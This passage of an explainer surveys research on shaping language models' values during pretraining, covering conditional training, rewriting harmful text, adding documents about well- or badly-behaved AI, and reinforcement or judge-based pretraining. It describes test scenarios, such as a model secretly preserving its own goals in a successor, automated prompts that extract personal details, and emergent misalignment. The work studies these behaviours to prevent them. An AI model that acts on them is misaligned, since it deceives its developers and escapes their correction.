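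Their most successful method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" mark before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. The model learns to predict both the marks and the text. With $c^i$ for the mark on segment $x^i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[\log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid \text{earlier text}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid \text{earlier text},\, c^i)\Big]$$

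The model still learns grammar and facts from offensive sentences, but it also learns that they follow the bad mark. To get acceptable text from the finished model, the user starts it off with the good mark. If the model has learned perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each text:

$$P(x \mid \text{good}) \propto P(x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x)$$

This has the same form as the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with the distribution of the training text, $P(x)$, in place of the reference model. Conditional training doesn't require sampling answers from the model, so it can start from random parameters.

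The marks contain very little information. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, a 20-token sentence provides about 60 bits, while its mark provides at most one. The model still learns almost everything from next-token prediction, and the marks only sort what it learns.

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the scores. Filtering drops the lowest-scoring documents and repeats the rest until the model has trained on the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a bad segment. The last two methods give high-scoring segments more weight in the loss.

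Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well and did best on code style, but a filtered model learns nothing from the removed text. On two of the three tasks, filtering moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a much larger model. The team used this distance as a rough sign of lost ability. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but hardly improved code style, and the weighting methods brought only small improvements on any task. Conditional training matched ordinary pretraining on language benchmarks but did worse at solving programming problems.

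The team then tested whether the marks could be added later in training. They took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training tokens and used marked text for the rest. For personal details, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with marks throughout, 0.0018 with marks in the second half and 0.0023 with marks in the last tenth. Another language model wrote prompts to make the models reveal personal details and improved them over ten rounds. The model trained with marks throughout did as badly after all ten rounds as a model with late marks did after one.

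This comparison does not isolate timing, because the models with marks throughout also saw two to ten times as much marked text. It also used only supervised fine-tuning for the late training. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse, so their results are little evidence of how early marks compare with well-tuned RLHF. But a tenth of all training tokens is already far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning.

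### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and rewrote much of the harmful text. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. Pages scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then became moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

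The team also inserted a warning mark at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes an answer, a search keeps several partial answers and repeatedly drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to a warning mark.

All the models then went through the same kind of instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and afterwards complied with almost no harmful requests. They differed after the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

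| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning marks and the special search | 8.4% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to such text if it has never seen any. When they introduced the warning marks only during instruction tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% for the model that had seen the marks in pretraining. This is some of the clearest evidence that the effects of early training last longer, though it comes from small models and one kind of further training.

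The best time to introduce safety data depends on how the model generates text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewritten and marked data but varied when the models began to see it. Some saw it from the start, and others saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the models that started later were usually the safest, and those that started at 20% best retained their safety after mathematics training. With the special search, the models that saw the data from the start did best, probably because they had more practice at linking the warning mark to unsafe text.

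Models that started training on safety data earlier also received more of it in total, but more data did not consistently make them safer. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, and the model trained on safety data from the start scored highest.

### Adding documents about AI

Pretraining text also includes news, fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on many such descriptions might predict that an AI assistant behaves this way, and then behave this way itself when it plays the assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each.

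One version learned from unfiltered text. For another, a list of blocked terms removed most discussion of AI, which made up about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from unfiltered text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as news articles, research papers and stories. In one set of synthetic documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation chose to behave well, and in the other it chose to behave badly.

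To measure misalignment, the team wrote 4,174 questions with the help of a language model. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions based on articles. The other 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

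| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The textbook result matters most because it shows that the model learned more than the right answers to situations it had read about.

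All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered version still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. But most of the post-training safety data concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the model itself, so the experiment does not show that early documents work better than preference labels aimed at the same behaviour. After post-training, the version with examples of bad behaviour was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which contradicts the simple idea that models imitate the AI systems they read about.

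Adding the documents only at the end of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. When the team added them in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%. Including ten times as many synthetic tokens throughout training lowered it to 13.2%.

Good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%, while adding them only late lowered it to 47%. With good examples throughout, scores on easy science questions and on everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, so chance may explain some of these drops. Choosing between two written actions is also a much simpler test than acting over many steps with real tools.

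### Rewards for predicting the text

Reinforcement learning can also be used in pretraining without preferences if the text supplies the reward. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) turned next-token prediction into a task with a checkable answer. Given "Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in July", the model writes out its reasoning and then guesses what comes next. It makes eight attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 if the guess matches the real text and 0 if it does not. The model learns from these rewards through GRPO.

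Despite the method's name, the team started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained and could write long chains of reasoning. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, skipping the tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest tokens, the original model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly but only 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first. After training, it was right 23.8% of the time when it reasoned first. Much of the training therefore went into making the model's reasoning usable for an unfamiliar task.

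RLVR then raised the original model's score on 200 reasoning questions from 51.2% to 52.7%, and the new model's from 56.3% to 58.3%. The new model kept its lead of about 11 questions but did not learn much faster. Ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics text reduced the original model's score to 10.7%, probably because it disrupted what the model had learned in post-training.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, gave a reward for any improvement in the prediction, even if the model would still have guessed wrong. The model writes a thought $c$ before the next token $x_t$ and receives

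$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the prediction without a thought from a slowly updated copy of the model. If a thought about the Apollo programme raises the probability of "1969" from 0.5 to 0.9, it earns 0.59. If it lowers the probability to 0.25, it loses 0.69. A thought that raises the probability of a rare word from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.3, although a guess at that word would still almost always have failed. The rewards can therefore differ between thoughts even when no guess succeeds, which avoids some of the trouble that pass-or-fail rewards have with rare successes. But the model must already be able to write thoughts that help.

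Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had finished pretraining, and to a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had nearly finished, after 19.8 trillion tokens. The table gives their average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. The comparison model for Qwen continued ordinary pretraining on the same text, and the one for Nemotron continued to 20 trillion tokens.

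| Model | Comparison model | With RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, before post-training | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, after SFT and RLVR | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron 12B, before post-training | 42.8% | 61.3% |
| Nemotron 12B, after SFT and RLVR | 65.3% | 68.1% |

In both models the lead shrank after post-training, from 18.5 points to 2.8 in Nemotron's case, although the team describes the gains as compounding with post-training. Most of Nemotron's early lead must have been in skills that ordinary post-training would have brought out anyway. The remaining lead is still useful, and extra computation does not seem to explain it. In a separate test on Qwen with equal compute, the method averaged 43.4% after 170 million tokens, while ordinary training reached 38.0% after 6 billion.

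Neither method teaches a model what people want, because a thought that helps to predict an insult receives as much reward as one that helps to predict an apology. Both methods move reinforcement learning into pretraining, but preferences are still introduced only afterwards.

### A judge during pretraining

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, uses preferences during pretraining. The method splits pretraining documents into an opening and the next 128 tokens. A judge model then scores several possible continuations of the opening for safety, factual accuracy or general quality. These include the original text, up to 16 attempts by the model being trained and, in some experiments, a safer version by another model. The model being trained then learns from the best continuation alone, or from the best and the worst with a form of DPO.

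Starting from a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters, the method raised the average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1. When the team trained for general quality instead, the judge preferred the new model's text to the original model's 86.3% of the time. The team used the same judge and prompt for training and testing, so the 86.3% partly reflects how well the model learned to produce text which that judge favours. Scores on standard benchmarks also rose, from 47.6% to 50.8%, and fitting the judge's preferences cannot explain that gain.

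The team also trained a model of the same size from random parameters. At first the judge mostly chose the original or rewritten text, and it chose the model's own attempts more often as the model improved. This is expected if preference training depends on the model sometimes succeeding, since an untrained model writes nothing worth choosing. Training on rewritten text alone raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, and the best version with a judge reached 97.5. The judge made much more difference to quality: the new model won 32.4% of comparisons against the fully pretrained model's text when trained with a judge, and 1.6% when trained on rewritten text alone.

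In a test without a judge, the team trained the pretrained model on its own unselected attempts, and the model ended up producing meaningless but safe strings of symbols. A judge can prevent this, but only because it has already been through both pretraining and post-training. The method therefore brings preferences into the new model's pretraining by relying on an older model that learned them after its own pretraining.

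### Why preferences still usually come late

The main practical advantage of a late stage is that developers can repeat it. Pretraining Olmo 3 took weeks, while a set of DPO runs took less than a day. If a developer decides that a model refuses too many medical questions, they can correct this within days using new preference pairs. If the rule for refusals is part of the pretraining data, the developer has to score or rewrite the text again and repeat much of the training.

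Labels collected after pretraining can also target the mistakes a model makes. For example, Olmo 3 gave in when users objected to its correct answers. Nobody writing pretraining documents would have known this, because developers can find such a fault only once they have a model to test.

A single base model can also serve several purposes. With two preference datasets, developers can train copies of the same base model to explain the moon landing without dates in an app for small children and with dates in an app for history students. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar use of one pretrained checkpoint. Beam's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining text. They then trained one copy of the model for capabilities and another for safety, and combined the two by distillation.

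The argument for introducing preferences during pretraining is that their effects may survive further training, which matters most for models with public weights. So far, most of the evidence comes from harmless further training, such as Maini's training on mathematics problems. Tice and colleagues also found that the effects of their good examples lasted through harmless training, but the examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general. Early shaping may therefore protect better against accidents than against deliberate attempts to undo it.

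Developers can also combine the two. In an Alignment Forum post, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak's team suggest testing a reward model through fine-tuning first, then using it in pretraining once it works well. Tice's results suggest an option that needs less compute, since adding documents in the last 1 billion tokens gave most of the benefit without requiring a new base model. Either way, early training best suits rules that will apply to every product and are unlikely to change, such as not helping people to make weapons. Developers can leave details such as the right length for an answer to a six-year-old to the later preference labels.
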